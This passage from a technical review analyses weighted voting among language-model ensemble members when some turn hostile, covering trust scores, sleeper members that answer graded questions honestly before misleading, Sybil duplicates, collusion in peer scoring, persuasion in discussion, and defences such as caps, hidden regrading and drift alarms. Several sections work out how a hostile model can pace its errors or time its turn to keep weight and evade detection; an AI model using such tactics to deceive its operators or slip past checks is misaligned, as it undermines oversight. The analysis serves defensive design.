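In the cleanest test, members did not discuss their answers. The system turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and picked the answer closest to the weighted average of these lists. Compared with equal weights, credibility scores raised accuracy by 3.6 points on school mathematics (to 57.6%), by 5.75 points on competition mathematics (to 32.75%) and by 2 points on mathematics and statistics questions from MMLU (to 37.0%). The two weighted rules of Stan and Napoletano gained far more, 36 to 52 points, on claims with a hostile majority. The difference is probably due partly to the lack of reversal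 and the weakness of the members, which had 3 billion parameters.

When the members could talk to each other, majority voting came second to credibility scoring on the MMLU questions and beat it on school mathematics, even though three of the five members were hostile. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that hostile members often changed their answers during the discussion and sometimes ended up with the right one, so they were much less persistent than those in the three-model test. Ebrahimi and colleagues also report that accuracy on the MMLU questions stayed within 2 points of 31% with one to four hostile members, though random guessing among four options would give 25%.

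The accuracy of the scores depends on the judge, which in most tests was GPT-4o mini. Replacing it with the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 cut the accuracy of the best team on school mathematics by 54%. Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that if a much stronger judge is available, giving it the question directly may be more effective. Graded questions avoid this problem because their right answers are already known.

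*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a wider range of rules in teams of ten with three hostile members, using 100 items each from competition mathematics, programming and recognizing emotions in text. Among the existing rules, the equal-weight vote was best on three of the four measures when there were no hostile members, but rules that weight members by past performance were best on all four under attack. On mathematics, the equal-weight vote led with 59.25% before the attacks, and a rule called Beta reputation led with 54.37% under attack. Beta reputation estimates each member's accuracy with the same kind of shrinkage as the beta-distribution weights for short tests. In the three-model test, equal votes were likewise competitive among honest members and fell behind once some were hostile.

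Zhang and colleagues' own system, MiniRep, did better than all of these on mathematics, scoring 66.75% without hostile members and 61.95% with them. It uses both past performance and a small language model that checks each new answer. MiniRep led the best rival by about 7.5 points in both conditions, so the attacks lowered its accuracy about as much as its rivals'. This suggests that its advantage comes mostly from selecting answers better in general, and little from resistance to attack. Results on the other tasks were mixed. On programming, MiniRep was 1.75 points behind the equal-weight vote without hostile members and only 0.23 points ahead of the best rival under attack.

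### Trust scores with newer models

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) used more recent models in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, which studied discussion instead of voting. They placed one hostile member in groups of four to eight copies of the same model. Before the discussion, every member answered ten graded questions. Each member's trust score was the square of its accuracy, so a member with 80% got 0.64. Every message carried its sender's score, and the prompt told members to follow the answer with the most trust behind it.

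The study measured how often honest members abandoned a right answer for a wrong one, on questions that they all got right when no attacker was present. Trust scores reduced this rate from 22% to 3% for Qwen3-235B, from 19% to 2% for GPT-5 mini and from 49% to 21% for the much smaller Ministral 3 14B. Ten graded questions were enough to reduce the influence of an attacker that was hostile from the start, but an attacker that answered those questions correctly benefited from the scores. These figures measure persuasion rather than voting accuracy, so they cannot show whether weighted votes would have been more accurate than equal votes.

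Scoring members on a random fifth of the questions during normal operation also worked for most models. It lowered the rate to 5% for Qwen3-235B and 2% for GPT-5 mini, but raised it from 10% to 16% for MiniMax-M2.5. Abedini and colleagues started every member at the same trust score in this setup, so a hostile member kept its influence until enough graded questions had come up.

Models can also judge each other's records. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), models saw the history of four peers and had to identify the most reliable one. On the exam questions of MMLU-Pro, most models succeeded more than 90% of the time. On GPQA, a harder set of science questions, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 stayed above 85%, while two small Qwen models scored 40% to 52.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. An ensemble of weak models would therefore do better to identify its reliable members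 with a program that counts right and wrong answers.

Trust scores can also be computed without using past answers. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) derives them from a model's attention, the internal values that determine how much each part of a text affects the processing of the others. The method detected more than 70% of malicious messages even when three of four members were hostile. Because it rates individual messages, it could in principle catch a member that has only just turned hostile, which scores based on previously graded questions cannot do.

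## How faulty members gain or exploit weight

An operator can use graded questions to identify a member that is always wrong, and a weighted vote can then discount or even reverse its answers. A hostile member therefore gains more by changing its behaviour after the operator sets the weights, influencing the other members, or obtaining more votes or better scores than its answers deserve. Each method violates an assumption behind the weights, and several also defeat an equal-weight vote.

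### Hostile members with unchanged weights

Suppose the ensemble of two strong members (90% accurate) and five weak ones (60%) answers questions with two options. Some members turn hostile and always give the wrong answer, but the operator keeps the old log-odds weights.

| Members that turn hostile | Equal-weight vote | Log-odds vote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.866 | 0.933 |
| One weak | 0.752 | 0.896 |
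| Two weak | 0.564 | 0.849 |
| Three weak | 0.292 | 0.810 |
| All five weak | 0 | 0.810 |
| One strong | 0.648 | 0.614 |
| One strong and one weak | 0.441 | 0.428 |
| Both strong | 0.337 | 0 |

Hostile weak members do limited harm to the log-odds vote, because the two strong members win whenever they agree, and both are right on 81% of questions. A hostile strong member does much more harm. When the other strong member is right, their weights cancel and the five weak members decide. When the other strong member is wrong, the two agree and outvote the weak members. If both strong members are hostile, they win every time. The weights therefore reduce the number of hostile members the ensemble can tolerate from three to one.

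An operator who thinks all members are equally likely to turn hostile should still prefer log-odds weights. If one randomly chosen member turns hostile, the log-odds vote is right with probability 0.815 and the equal-weight vote with probability 0.722. If two do, these probabilities fall to 0.608 and 0.494. The weights become a disadvantage when an attacker can choose its targets, or when strong members are more likely to fail than weak ones.

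### Sleepers and fixed weights

A sleeper exploits the assumption that members will answer later questions as they answered the graded ones. Stan and Napoletano tested this with their three small models, two of which answered the graded claims honestly and then argued for wrong answers on all the later ones. The rule with one reliability per member scored 0.17, while the equal-weight vote scored 0.37.

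The weighted vote recovered as a growing share of the grading data came from after the change. It reached 0.45 when that share was 20%, 0.56 at 30%, 0.63 at 40% and 0.72 when all the data showed the hostile behaviour. The rule with a confusion matrix per member recovered more slowly at first, reaching 0.26 at 20%, because it has more to estimate. It overtook the weighted vote at about 60% and ended at 0.90. The exclusion rule stayed at 0.20 until about half of the data showed the change, when the sleepers' measured accuracy fell to chance.

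The gap between 0.17 and 0.37 probably overstates the harm done by unequal weights, because the weighted rule also uses the later rounds of discussion, while the equal-weight vote does not. A version that used all three rounds but weighted every member equally scored 0.205 when the same number of members were hostile throughout. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from counting what members did in the discussion.

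The seven-model example isolates the effect of the weights. Suppose both strong members are sleepers, and a share *f* of the grading data comes from after they turned. Each then has a measured accuracy of 0.9(1 − *f*). If the test is long enough that sampling error is negligible, the log-odds vote recovers in steps as *f* increases.

| Share of grading data after the change | Accuracy of the log-odds vote |
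|---|---|
| Below 18% | 0 |
| 18% to 28% | 0.078 |
| 28% to 39% | 0.337 |
| 39% to 50% | 0.683 |
| 50% to 61% | 0.913 |
| 61% to 70% | 0.990 |
| Above 70% | 1 |

The equal-weight vote scores 0.337 throughout, so weighting lowers the score until 28% of the data show the change and raises it only after 39%. The scores in the last rows are so high because the sleepers' weights have become negative.

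A faulty member can also exploit negative weights. Suppose a weak member deliberately gets 90% of the graded questions wrong, which gives it a weight of −2.197, and afterwards always answers correctly. Each of its right answers then counts against the truth as heavily as a wrong answer from a strong member. The accuracy of the log-odds vote falls to 0.810, lower than if the member had kept its small positive weight and always been wrong (0.896). The accuracy of the equal-weight vote would rise to 0.942, because it gains a member that is always right.

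A sleeper gains nothing by waiting in an equal-weight vote. It still has only one vote after it turns hostile, so it does exactly as much damage as a member that was hostile from the start.

### Sleepers and weights that keep changing

Updating the weights after every question shortens the attack by an amount that depends on the update rule. Under the Weighted Majority algorithm with β = ½, a member's weight halves with each mistake. Suppose one of seven members has made eight fewer mistakes than each of the others, so its weight is 2⁸, or 256, when each of theirs is 1. If it then turns hostile and answers wrongly while the other six answer correctly, its weight in successive rounds is 256, 128, 64, 32, 16, 8 and 4. The other six have a combined weight of 6, so the hostile member outvotes them in the first six rounds and loses the seventh.

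In general, a member with a lead of *L* halvings over each of the *n* − 1 others can mislead the vote for

$$\lceil L-\log_2(n-1)\rceil$$

rounds in a row. If the others are right 80% of the time and the sleeper is always right while it waits, its lead grows by about one halving every five questions, so a lead of eight takes about 40 questions. Nothing in the algorithm limits the lead. After 500 questions it is about 100 halvings, enough for 98 wrong decisions in a row.

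If weights are instead the log-odds of a running score, a member that has answered 500 questions correctly has only about three times the weight of a member with 80% accuracy. This assumes shrinkage that counts as 14 right and 6 wrong answers, which gives the first member odds of 514 to 6. It can never outvote six members with 80% accuracy that agree. But its score also falls slowly, and it must give more than 120 wrong answers before its weight drops to that of an 80% member.

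Both calculations assume that the operator learns the right answer to every question. If the operator grades only a random fifth of them, as Abedini and colleagues did in one of their setups, the six rounds in the halving example take about 30 questions.

A more careful attacker uses up its lead in weight gradually. *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020) studies an ensemble with one honest member of accuracy μ and one hostile member that has access to the right answers. The system's output is the weighted average of the two members' answers, and its loss is the distance from the right answer. This loss equals the error rate of the randomized Weighted Majority algorithm, which follows a single member chosen at random with probability proportional to its weight.

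If the hostile member must choose all its answers in advance, it can do no better in the long run than always lie, as Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues (2020) prove in *Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert*. Its weight soon vanishes, and the average loss approaches 1 − μ, the honest member's own error rate. But a hostile member that watches its weight can do more damage. In one strategy that Bayraktar and colleagues analyse, it lies when its share of the weight is ρ. Once a lie has cost it weight, it tells the truth until the honest member makes a mistake and its share returns to ρ. The average loss is then

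$$1-\mu+\mu(1-\mu)\,(\rho-\rho'),$$

where ρ′ is its share after the penalty. With μ = 0.8, β = ½ and equal starting weights, ρ is 1/2 and ρ′ is 1/3, so the loss is 22.7% instead of 20%. The hostile member lies on only one question in five.

They also prove that no strategy can push the long-run loss above 1 − μ², which is 36% here. They conclude that the algorithm cannot resist corruption by malicious experts. That is true in that the hostile member causes extra loss, but with fixed equal weights it could cause a 60% loss by always lying.

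Zhang and colleagues tested sleepers in teams of ten that wrote programs for 100 tasks. Three members behaved honestly for the first 30 tasks and attacked on the other 70. The reputation rules changed their weights after every task. Besides Beta reputation, the rules included EigenTrust, which comes from file-sharing networks, and TrueSkill, a rating system for players of online games.

| Tasks solved (%) | No attack | Higher-ranked models hostile | Lower-ranked models hostile |
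|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight vote | 83 | 45 | 48 |
| Beta reputation | 79 | 75 | 80 |
| EigenTrust | 79 | 78 | 79 |
| TrueSkill | 77 | 51 | 79 |

Beta reputation failed on six of the 70 attacked tasks that it would otherwise have solved, while TrueSkill failed on 28. TrueSkill's result also depended heavily on which members turned faulty, as in the seven-model example. The test is encouraging for weights that the operator updates often, but the feedback after each task came from a small language model that rated the programs, and that feedback is only as reliable as the model's ability to spot bad ones. The equal-weight vote's steep fall also may not carry over to questions with fixed answers, where three equal votes cannot beat seven that agree.

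### Faults that move between members

Each weight belongs to one member, so weights can be used to distinguish a faulty member only if the fault stays with that member. For each claim, Stan and Napoletano picked two of their three members at random and changed a share of those members' recorded moves to favour the wrong answer.

| Share of moves changed | Equal-weight vote | One reliability per member | Confusion matrix per member |
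|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.734 | 0.751 | 0.758 |
| 20% | 0.674 | 0.664 | 0.656 |
| 40% | 0.562 | 0.557 | 0.554 |
| 60% | 0.410 | 0.469 | 0.599 |
| 80% | 0.232 | 0.402 | 0.716 |
| 100% | 0.055 | 0.304 | 0.811 |

At 20% and 40%, neither weighted rule beats the equal-weight vote. At higher shares, all three rules are less accurate than the fault-free ensemble, though the confusion matrix eventually recovers. The simpler rule compares each member's reliability with the group's average, but a rotating fault lowers all three members equally, so none stands out. The confusion matrix records each member's absolute accuracy. When two of three members are hostile on every claim, each member is wrong most of the time, so the rule reverses all their votes. This doesn't require weights, since reversing the equal-weight vote would have been right on about 94% of the claims.

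That recovery requires a hostile majority on almost every question, which an attacker can easily avoid. If one member of the seven-model ensemble, chosen at random for each question, is hostile, every member still scores better than chance on a long test, and the operator cannot tell that the hostile role is rotating. The log-odds weights still help because the strong members are still more accurate on average. The weighted vote scores 0.815, compared with 0.722 for equal weights.

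Zhang and colleagues also tried an attack in which only some of the three hostile members misbehave on any one task. When the higher-ranked models were hostile, the equal-weight vote solved 81% of the programming tasks and Beta reputation solved 78%, close to their scores without an attack. Taking turns makes hostile members harder to identify, but fewer of them attack at once.

### Hostile members that change their wrong answers

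On questions with more than two options, a hostile member can change which wrong answers it tends to give while remaining hostile. Describing a member with a confusion matrix requires assuming that its pattern of errors stays the same, while using a single reliability value requires only the weaker assumption that the member remains unreliable.

Stan and Napoletano tested ensembles in which two of three members were hostile and picked either a random wrong answer or the most defensible wrong answer. When the hostile members kept to the same pattern, the confusion-matrix rule scored up to 0.842 on the biomedical questions of PubMedQA. When the operator fitted the weights under one pattern and used them under the other, its scores on PubMedQA and MMLU fell to between 0.528 and 0.578. Logistic stacking lost 8 to 15 points on PubMedQA and scored as low as 0.319 on MMLU. The rule with one reliability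 per member scored between 0.531 and 0.708 after the change, and Stan and Napoletano consider it the only safe choice between refits.

The comparison did not include the equal-weight vote. Its weights are not based on graded questions, so they cannot become outdated when members change their pattern of answers. But with two of three members hostile, its accuracy was already so low that it could not fall much further. Hostile members can still lower the accuracy of an equal-weight vote by switching from scattered wrong answers to a single shared one.

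### Influence on honest members through discussion

If members discuss a question before they vote, a hostile member can change other members' votes. In one of Stan and Napoletano's psychology questions, the honest member gave the right answer, "relative deprivation". Both hostile members challenged it in the next round, and it switched to their answer and did not switch back.

When one of three members was hostile, honest members switched to the hostile answer 10.9% of the time on true-or-false claims, 18.6% on PubMedQA and 2.9% on MMLU. With two hostile members, the rate on PubMedQA was 35.3%. Suppose one weak member of the seven-model ensemble is hostile and each honest member independently abandons 10.9% of its right answers. The accuracy of the log-odds vote then falls from 0.896 to 0.759, and that of the equal-weight vote from 0.752 to 0.594. Persuasion lowers the log-odds vote's accuracy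 far more than the hostile member's own vote did, since that vote reduced it only from 0.933 to 0.896.

Counting only the votes cast before the discussion avoids this. With two of three members hostile, the rule with one reliability per member scored 0.933 on claims when it used only first answers and 0.736 when it used all three rounds. First answers gave the better result in eleven of twelve comparisons across the two weighted rules, three datasets, and one or two hostile members. Ignoring the discussion loses little accuracy. Among honest members, the later rounds corrected 82 decisions on MMLU and made 51 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 31 in 1,500, and the gain on claims was smaller.

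A hostile member can influence the consensus even without a vote. In *Persuasion from Within* (2026), three honest members and one hostile insider exchange messages, but the insider's position does not count towards the consensus. The insider can succeed only by changing the others' minds, and where members weigh each other's stated confidence, it can claim to be highly confident.

Trust scores that members can see can make it easier for a sleeper to persuade them. If members follow the most trusted answer, as Abedini and colleagues instructed theirs to do, a sleeper with a high score influences the honest members' answers as well as the final count.

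Equal weights do not prevent this, because an honest member that switches to the wrong answer casts a full vote for it. The equal-weight vote in the three-model test avoided this problem only because it counted the members' first answers.

### Repetition and duplicate identities

Every voting rule depends on counting the right number of votes for each member, and a system that counts statements in a discussion can get this wrong. When Stan and Napoletano first told hostile members to maintain their position in every round, those members proposed their answer about 2.9 times per question, while honest members proposed theirs about once. An equal-weight count of the proposals fell to 0.29. The weighted rule rose to 0.996 because the hostile members already had negative weights, so each repetition added more evidence for the opposite answer. A sleeper with a positive weight would have gained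 from repetition. Counting one vote per member removes the problem for both rules.

Counting members does not help if one party controls several of them. Such an attack is called a Sybil attack, after a 2002 paper by John Douceur, and is easiest in open networks where anyone can register a model. Suppose an attacker adds new members to the seven-model ensemble. These members may do well or badly on the graded questions, but afterwards they always vote for the wrong answer.

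| Hostile members added | Equal-weight vote | Log-odds vote, graded at 60% | Log-odds vote, graded at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.866 | 0.933 | 0.933 |
| 2 | 0.614 | 0.871 | 0.553 |
| 4 | 0.287 | 0.824 | 0 |

An equal-weight vote has no defence against an attacker who registers under several names, because each name gets a full vote. Log-odds weights help as long as the new members look mediocre. But an attacker with access to one good model can register it four times, and each copy gets the full weight of a strong member. Weights based on a scarce resource avoid this flaw. In Tendermint, for example, votes are weighted in proportion to deposits, so splitting one deposit among four names does not increase its total weight.

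An operator may compare answers to find duplicate members, so colluding members may vary their solutions to avoid detection. Zhang and colleagues tested ensembles of ten in which three hostile members gave different solutions leading to the same wrong answer. When the hostile members were two copies of the strongest model and one weaker model, accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 73% to 53% with equal-weight voting, from 71% to 54% with Beta reputation, and from 79% to 73% with their own system. Their system caps the combined influence of members that run the same model, but someone has to specify which members those are.

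### Collusion in peer scoring

Letting members set each other's weights is safe only if they score honestly, or at least if dishonest scores do not agree with one another. Suppose each of seven members distributes one unit of weight among the group, and a member's final weight is the average of what it receives. Five honest members divide their units evenly among all seven, while two hostile members divide theirs only between themselves. The hostile pair ends up with 49% of the weight, compared with 29% if every member had divided its unit evenly.

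The hostile pair then wins a two-option vote if even one honest member is wrong, because each honest member has 10% of the weight. If the honest members are each right 80% of the time, the group's accuracy is 0.328, the probability that all five are right. With equal votes, the same group's accuracy would be 0.737.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that malicious models may evaluate others dishonestly, and they rely on their protocol's weights to limit the harm. Their simulations could not test whether the weights do so, because the trust scores did not come from other members.

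Some systems try to catch dishonest scorers by comparing them with the consensus. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026) updates the weight of each evaluator after every round by

$$w \leftarrow w\,\bigl(1+\lambda(0.5-d)\bigr),$$

within a fixed minimum and maximum, where *d* is the normalized distance between the evaluator's score and the consensus and λ sets the speed of change. The rule needs no known answers and penalizes a lone evaluator that keeps giving extreme scores. It assumes, however, that the consensus is honest. If colluding evaluators control it, the honest ones are the outliers. With λ = 0.1, suppose the colluders have a distance of 0.1 and the honest evaluators 0.6. The colluders' weights grow by 4% per round and the honest ones shrink by 1%, so after 50 rounds the ratio between them has grown almost twelvefold, unless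 the limits stop it earlier.

Hostile evaluators without such control can still keep their weight by choosing when to give false scores. A score as far as possible from the consensus (*d* = 1) multiplies the evaluator's weight by 0.95, and a score that matches the consensus (*d* = 0) multiplies it by 1.05. An evaluator that alternates between the two loses about 0.25% of its weight every two rounds, so it can give false scores half the time for hundreds of rounds before its weight falls noticeably.

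Giving all evaluators equal weight removes their incentive to inflate each other's standing, but they can still collude when scoring answers, as the hostile evaluators did in Jo's test of DecentLLMs.

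## Limiting the weight that any member can hold

Most of these attacks do more damage when the faulty member has a large weight. An operator who cannot rule them out can limit the combined weight of any few members. The tightest such limit gives every member the same weight.

### Equal weights minimize the largest share

Suppose *n* members have weights that are zero or positive and add up to 1, and an attacker takes over the *f* heaviest. If the attacker instead picked *f* members at random, each member would be in the group with probability *f*/*n*, so the group's average weight would be *f*/*n*. The heaviest group weighs at least as much as the average one:

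$$\max_{|S|=f}\;\sum_{i\in S} w_i \;\ge\; \frac{f}{n}.$$

The two sides are equal only if all groups of *f* members weigh the same. Swapping a group member for a member outside the group then leaves the group's total weight unchanged, so all the weights must be equal. Equal weights therefore minimize the largest share that any *f* members can hold, for every *f* below *n*. The equal-weight vote is the cautious choice in this sense, because the operator does not need to predict which members will turn hostile, or how many.

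The argument applies only to the worst case. If the hostile members are chosen at random, they hold *f*/*n* of the weight on average, however the weights are set, and log-odds weights are more accurate in the seven-model example.

In *Designing Stable Elections*, Heilman (2021) proves a related result for an attacker who sees the votes on a two-option question and can then change any *k* of them. Among rules under which each option wins in half of all possible vote patterns, simple majority has the fewest patterns in which the attacker can change the result. With seven members, there are 128 possible patterns, and changing one vote can change the result in 70 of them with equal weights and in 96 with the log-odds weights of the example. This count treats all patterns as equally likely, although good members produce lopsided votes more often than close ones. Heilman considers it unclear whether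 the proof extends to more than two options.

### Maximum tolerance leaves no room for weights

With a trusted counter, *f* hostile members cannot win a two-option vote if the *f* heaviest members hold less than half of the total weight. An ensemble of 2*f* + 1 members can tolerate at most *f* hostile members, because tolerating *f* + 1 would require every group of *f* + 1 members to hold less weight than the remaining *f*, which is impossible.

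If the ensemble reaches that maximum and ties never occur, any *f* + 1 members that agree will win, because the other *f* cannot. A larger group also wins, because it faces fewer opponents. The side with more members therefore always wins, as in a simple majority vote, even if the weights differ slightly.

*Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (Nakada, Nitzan and Ui, 2025) reaches the same rule from a different requirement. If no weight is negative and the rule must treat all members alike, only the simple majority vote qualifies.

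Spare members create room for weighting. Let *h* members have weight *v* and the rest weight 1, with *h* no larger than *f*. The ensemble tolerates *f* hostile members if

$$v < 1+\frac{n-2f}{h}.$$

In an ensemble of seven members, two of them strong, *v* must stay below 1.5 to tolerate three hostile members and below 2.5 to tolerate two. The weights begin to change results at these same points. With two more weak members, the operator could double the strong members' votes and still tolerate three hostile members. This nine-member ensemble would have an accuracy of 0.924, compared with 0.866 for an equal-weight vote among the original seven. Tolerating three hostile members with the full log-odds weights would take 15 members, 13 of them weak.

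Consensus protocols need spare members for the same reason, and they need more of them because hostile members must hold less than a third of the weight. WHEAT, a protocol for servers spread around the world, has 3*f* + 1 + Δ members, where Δ is the number of spares. WHEAT gives the 2*f* best-connected members a weight of 1 + Δ/*f* and the others a weight of 1, as *Chasing the Speed of Light* (2023) explains. *Exploring Adaptive Byzantine Quorum Systems to Improve Latency in the WAN* (2026) defines the weight of a quorum as 2*f* times the larger weight, plus 1.

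WHEAT uses weights to gain speed, but an operator could instead give the extra weight to accurate members. A seven-member ensemble that must withstand only one hostile member has three spares, so the two strong members can each have weight 4 while the other five have weight 1. A quorum then needs 9 of the 13 votes. If the ensemble must withstand any two hostile members, it has no spares, and the formula makes all weights equal.

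More than two levels of weight are possible. In a five-server example with one tolerated fault, *Robust and Automated Reconfiguration of Byzantine Wide-Area Replication* (2026) gives three servers a weight of 5.125 each, one a weight of 2, and one a weight of 1. This reduces the delay from about 152 to 125 milliseconds.

### A cap in the seven-model example

A cap that gives each strong member two votes and each weak member one lies between the two rules compared so far. In the table, the questions have two options, strong members are right 90% of the time, weak members are right 60% of the time, and hostile members are always wrong.

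| | Equal weights | Capped weights | Log-odds weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of strong and weak members | 1 and 1 | 2 and 1 | 2.197 and 0.405 |
| Share of the two heaviest members | 29% | 44% | 68% |
| Share of the three heaviest members | 43% | 56% | 75% |
| Tolerance | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Hostile members tolerated without a trusted counter | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Accuracy without faults | 0.866 | 0.925 | 0.933 |
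| One weak member hostile | 0.752 | 0.875 | 0.896 |
| Two weak members hostile | 0.564 | 0.797 | 0.849 |
| One strong member hostile | 0.648 | 0.622 | 0.614 |
| One strong and one weak member hostile | 0.441 | 0.428 | 0.428 |
| Both strong members hostile | 0.337 | 0.078 | 0 |
| One member hostile, chosen at random | 0.722 | 0.803 | 0.815 |
| Two members hostile, chosen at random | 0.494 | 0.587 | 0.608 |

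Without faults, the cap lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point and keeps almost nine tenths of the gain from weighting. Its benefit is also small. The cap raises the number of faulty members the group can tolerate from one to two, but this tolerance assumes that the honest members agree on the right answer, and members with 60% accuracy seldom do. When both strong members are hostile, all five weak members must be right to outvote them, so the group is right only 7.8% of the time.

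The cap helps more on easy questions. Suppose both strong members are hostile and each weak member is right 95% of the time on some class of questions. The capped vote is then right on 77.4% of those questions, the equal-weight vote on 97.7% and the log-odds vote on none. An operator worried mainly about an attack on the best models should therefore improve the other models first, since a cap can only let those models decide the vote.

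### Limits in recent systems

A limit on a member's weight does not necessarily limit its share of the total weight. Stan and Napoletano keep each member's adjusted reliability between 0.05 and 0.95, which in effect keeps its log-odds weight between −2.944 and 2.944. But a member with the maximum weight still outweighs seven members with 60% accuracy combined. Like shrinkage, the limit stops a perfect test score from producing an infinite weight, but it does not guarantee that the ensemble can tolerate even one faulty member.

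Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, use a more gradual limit. Each member assigns probabilities to all the options of a graded question. Its score $s_i$ is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the right one, so a confident mistake costs more than a hesitant one. The weight is

$$w_i = \frac{e^{\tau s_i}}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_j}}.$$

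Setting τ = 0 makes all the weights equal, and a very large τ gives nearly all the weight to the best scorer. Zheng and Zhang normally use τ = 1. At that setting, before normalization, a member that is always certain and right has weight 1, and one that spreads its probability evenly over four options has weight 0.25. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best single model in their mixed panel, would have a weight of about 0.72 on MMLU, roughly three times that of the member that spreads its probability evenly. With τ = 5, the ratio would be about 200. A member that is often confidently wrong can fall far below 0.25, so the rule can take away much more weight than it can add.

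Among three strong models of similar quality, weighting made little difference. On MMLU, the equal-weight vote scored 94.2% and the weighted rule 94.0%. After four models of varying quality were added, the equal-weight vote scored 92.3% and the weighted rule 94.3%. On the harder MMLU-Pro, the larger ensemble scored 84.2% with equal weights and 87.8% with the weighted rule. The best single model scored 93.5% on MMLU and 88.0% on MMLU-Pro. Zheng and Zhang also report that the method remained robust when they added artificial members that answered at random, always picked the same option or were confidently wrong. These faults are persistent, so the graded questions can reveal them. Sleepers would still have an advantage. If four honest members each have weight 0.72 and three sleepers have perfect scores, the sleepers hold 51% of the total weight, so even this mild weighting lowers the number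 of faulty members the ensemble can tolerate from three to two.

Besides capping copies of one model, Zhang and colleagues' MiniRep reduces a member's weight when its current answer disagrees with the others or when a small checking model rates that answer poorly. It then selects seven of the ten members for the weighted vote. Because the reduction depends on the current answer, MiniRep can act against a sleeper on its first bad answer, before any regrading.

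In eight programming tests with hostile members that first built up a reputation, MiniRep beat the best rival rule in five, tied with it in two and lost to it in one. The gains were 1 to 3 points over rivals that solved 78% to 82% of the tasks. In an emotion-labeling test without an attack, MiniRep scored 2 points below the equal-weight vote on a measure that gives partial credit. Zhang and colleagues compare complete systems, so the tests don't show how much of the benefit comes from the cap on copies.

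When members give scores instead of votes, the operator can keep equal weights and limit the effect of extreme scores. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) replaces the average score of a panel of judges with the geometric median, which Jo also used. Faulty judges can move this median arbitrarily far only if they make up at least half of the panel, even if scores are unbounded. In tests with 13 open models, the median did about 19% better than the average against scores that were plausible on each criterion but wrong in combination.

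The median did better than the average by orders of magnitude when errors fell far outside the scoring scale, but a simple range check would catch most of those errors. The average is better when errors are ordinary and random. When a large panel scores a single criterion with normally distributed errors, the median needs about 57% more judges to match the average's precision.

Weights also need a lower limit. Bai and colleagues recommend ignoring members that seem worse than chance, so that a malicious member cannot exploit a negative weight by answering correctly. When a weak member does this in the seven-model example, a lower limit of zero raises the accuracy of the log-odds vote from 0.810 to 0.927. However, the limit also prevents the operator from making use of members that are reliably wrong, which were the source of the largest gains in the three-model test.

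Penalties that grow with each offence limit a member that misbehaves only occasionally. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) studies agents that report on one another, with a reputation that starts at 2/3 and falls to 1/2 after one false report. If each report counts equally, an agent can keep its starting reputation while making one false report for every two valid ones. A stricter version allows false reports only up to roughly the square root of the total number of reports, instead of a fixed share. This works for provable lies but poorly for ordinary answers, because an honest model with a 5% error rate makes mistakes in proportion to the number of questions and would eventually exceed any square-root limit.

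### One vote per member, before any discussion

Counting one vote per member prevents a member from gaining influence by repeating itself. The rule appears to have little downside. When hostile members in the three-model test made one move per round, like the other members, Stan and Napoletano's analyses agreed whether they counted every move or one vote per member. One party can still register several members under this rule. Tying votes to a scarce resource prevents that, but *On Fairness in Voting Consensus Protocols* (2020) warns that doing so may encourage centralization and make members less anonymous.

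Collecting the votes before members see each other's answers prevents hostile members from persuading honest ones. In the three-model test, this nearly always raised accuracy under attack. With two hostile members on PubMedQA, for example, it raised the score of the rule that assigns each member a single reliability from 0.471 to 0.588.

If no members are hostile, voting on first answers alone loses the few corrections that discussion would have made. Of 900 decisions on PubMedQA, the later rounds corrected 48 and spoiled 40. The answers' probabilities may suffer more. On the true-or-false claims, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.150 when reliability was estimated from first answers alone and 0.080 when it was estimated from all the moves. An operator can still let members discuss a question after voting to produce an explanation for the user, as long as the discussion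 cannot change the votes. None of this helps against a sleeper or against honest members that share a mistake.

### Regrading on questions that members cannot recognize

Regrading limits how long a sleeper can use its old weight. But if members can distinguish graded questions from ordinary ones, a hostile member can keep its weight indefinitely by answering the graded ones correctly, which makes a fixed exam a poor choice. The property manager could instead have a lawyer check a random fifth of the live lease questions after the models have voted, so that the models cannot distinguish the graded questions when they answer.

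Suppose she suspends a strong member after three wrong answers in a row on checked questions. A strong member that turns hostile and always answers wrongly then lasts about 15 questions. An honest member with 90% accuracy would trigger the rule by chance about once in 1,100 checked questions, but one with 60% accuracy would trigger it about once in 24, so weak members need a longer limit. With a limit of eight, an honest member with 60% accuracy would be suspended about once in 2,500 checked questions, and a weak member that turns hostile would last about 40 questions, so she catches hostile members soonest when they have the most weight.

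A patient attacker does better under the three-mistake rule. A strong member that deliberately answers one question in five wrongly, and otherwise behaves as before, lasts about 310 questions, long enough to make about 60 deliberate errors. Regrading also adds work, because the lawyer has to check two hundred of every thousand leases.

### Drift alarms and simpler weights

The operator can compare each new set of graded answers with an old one instead of waiting for a run of mistakes. Stan and Napoletano fit a confusion matrix for each member to both sets. For each member and each right answer, they take half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new probabilities, then average the results over members and right answers. With two options, each half-sum is the size of the change in the member's accuracy when that answer is right.

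The drift between two sets of answers from honest members was 0.033, which is the noise level. When two of the three members were sleepers and 20% of the new answers came from after they turned, the drift was 0.074, more than twice the noise. It rose to 0.105 when 30% of the answers came from after the turn. With only 10%, it was 0.036, which is indistinguishable from noise, so the alarm can miss a change that recent. The alarm also detected hostile members that changed which wrong answers they gave, with a drift of 0.202 on PubMedQA and 0.193 on MMLU, against noise levels of 0.068 and 0.110.

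Averaging over members makes the alarm less sensitive in a larger ensemble. If one strong member of seven turns hostile and shows it in a fifth of its new answers, that member's accuracy falls by 18 points, but the average change is only 2.6 points. Tracking each member's accuracy separately avoids this. The alarm also needs more graded questions than the weights do. With 25 questions in each set, chance alone would change the measured accuracy of a member that is right 70% of the time by about 10 points on average.

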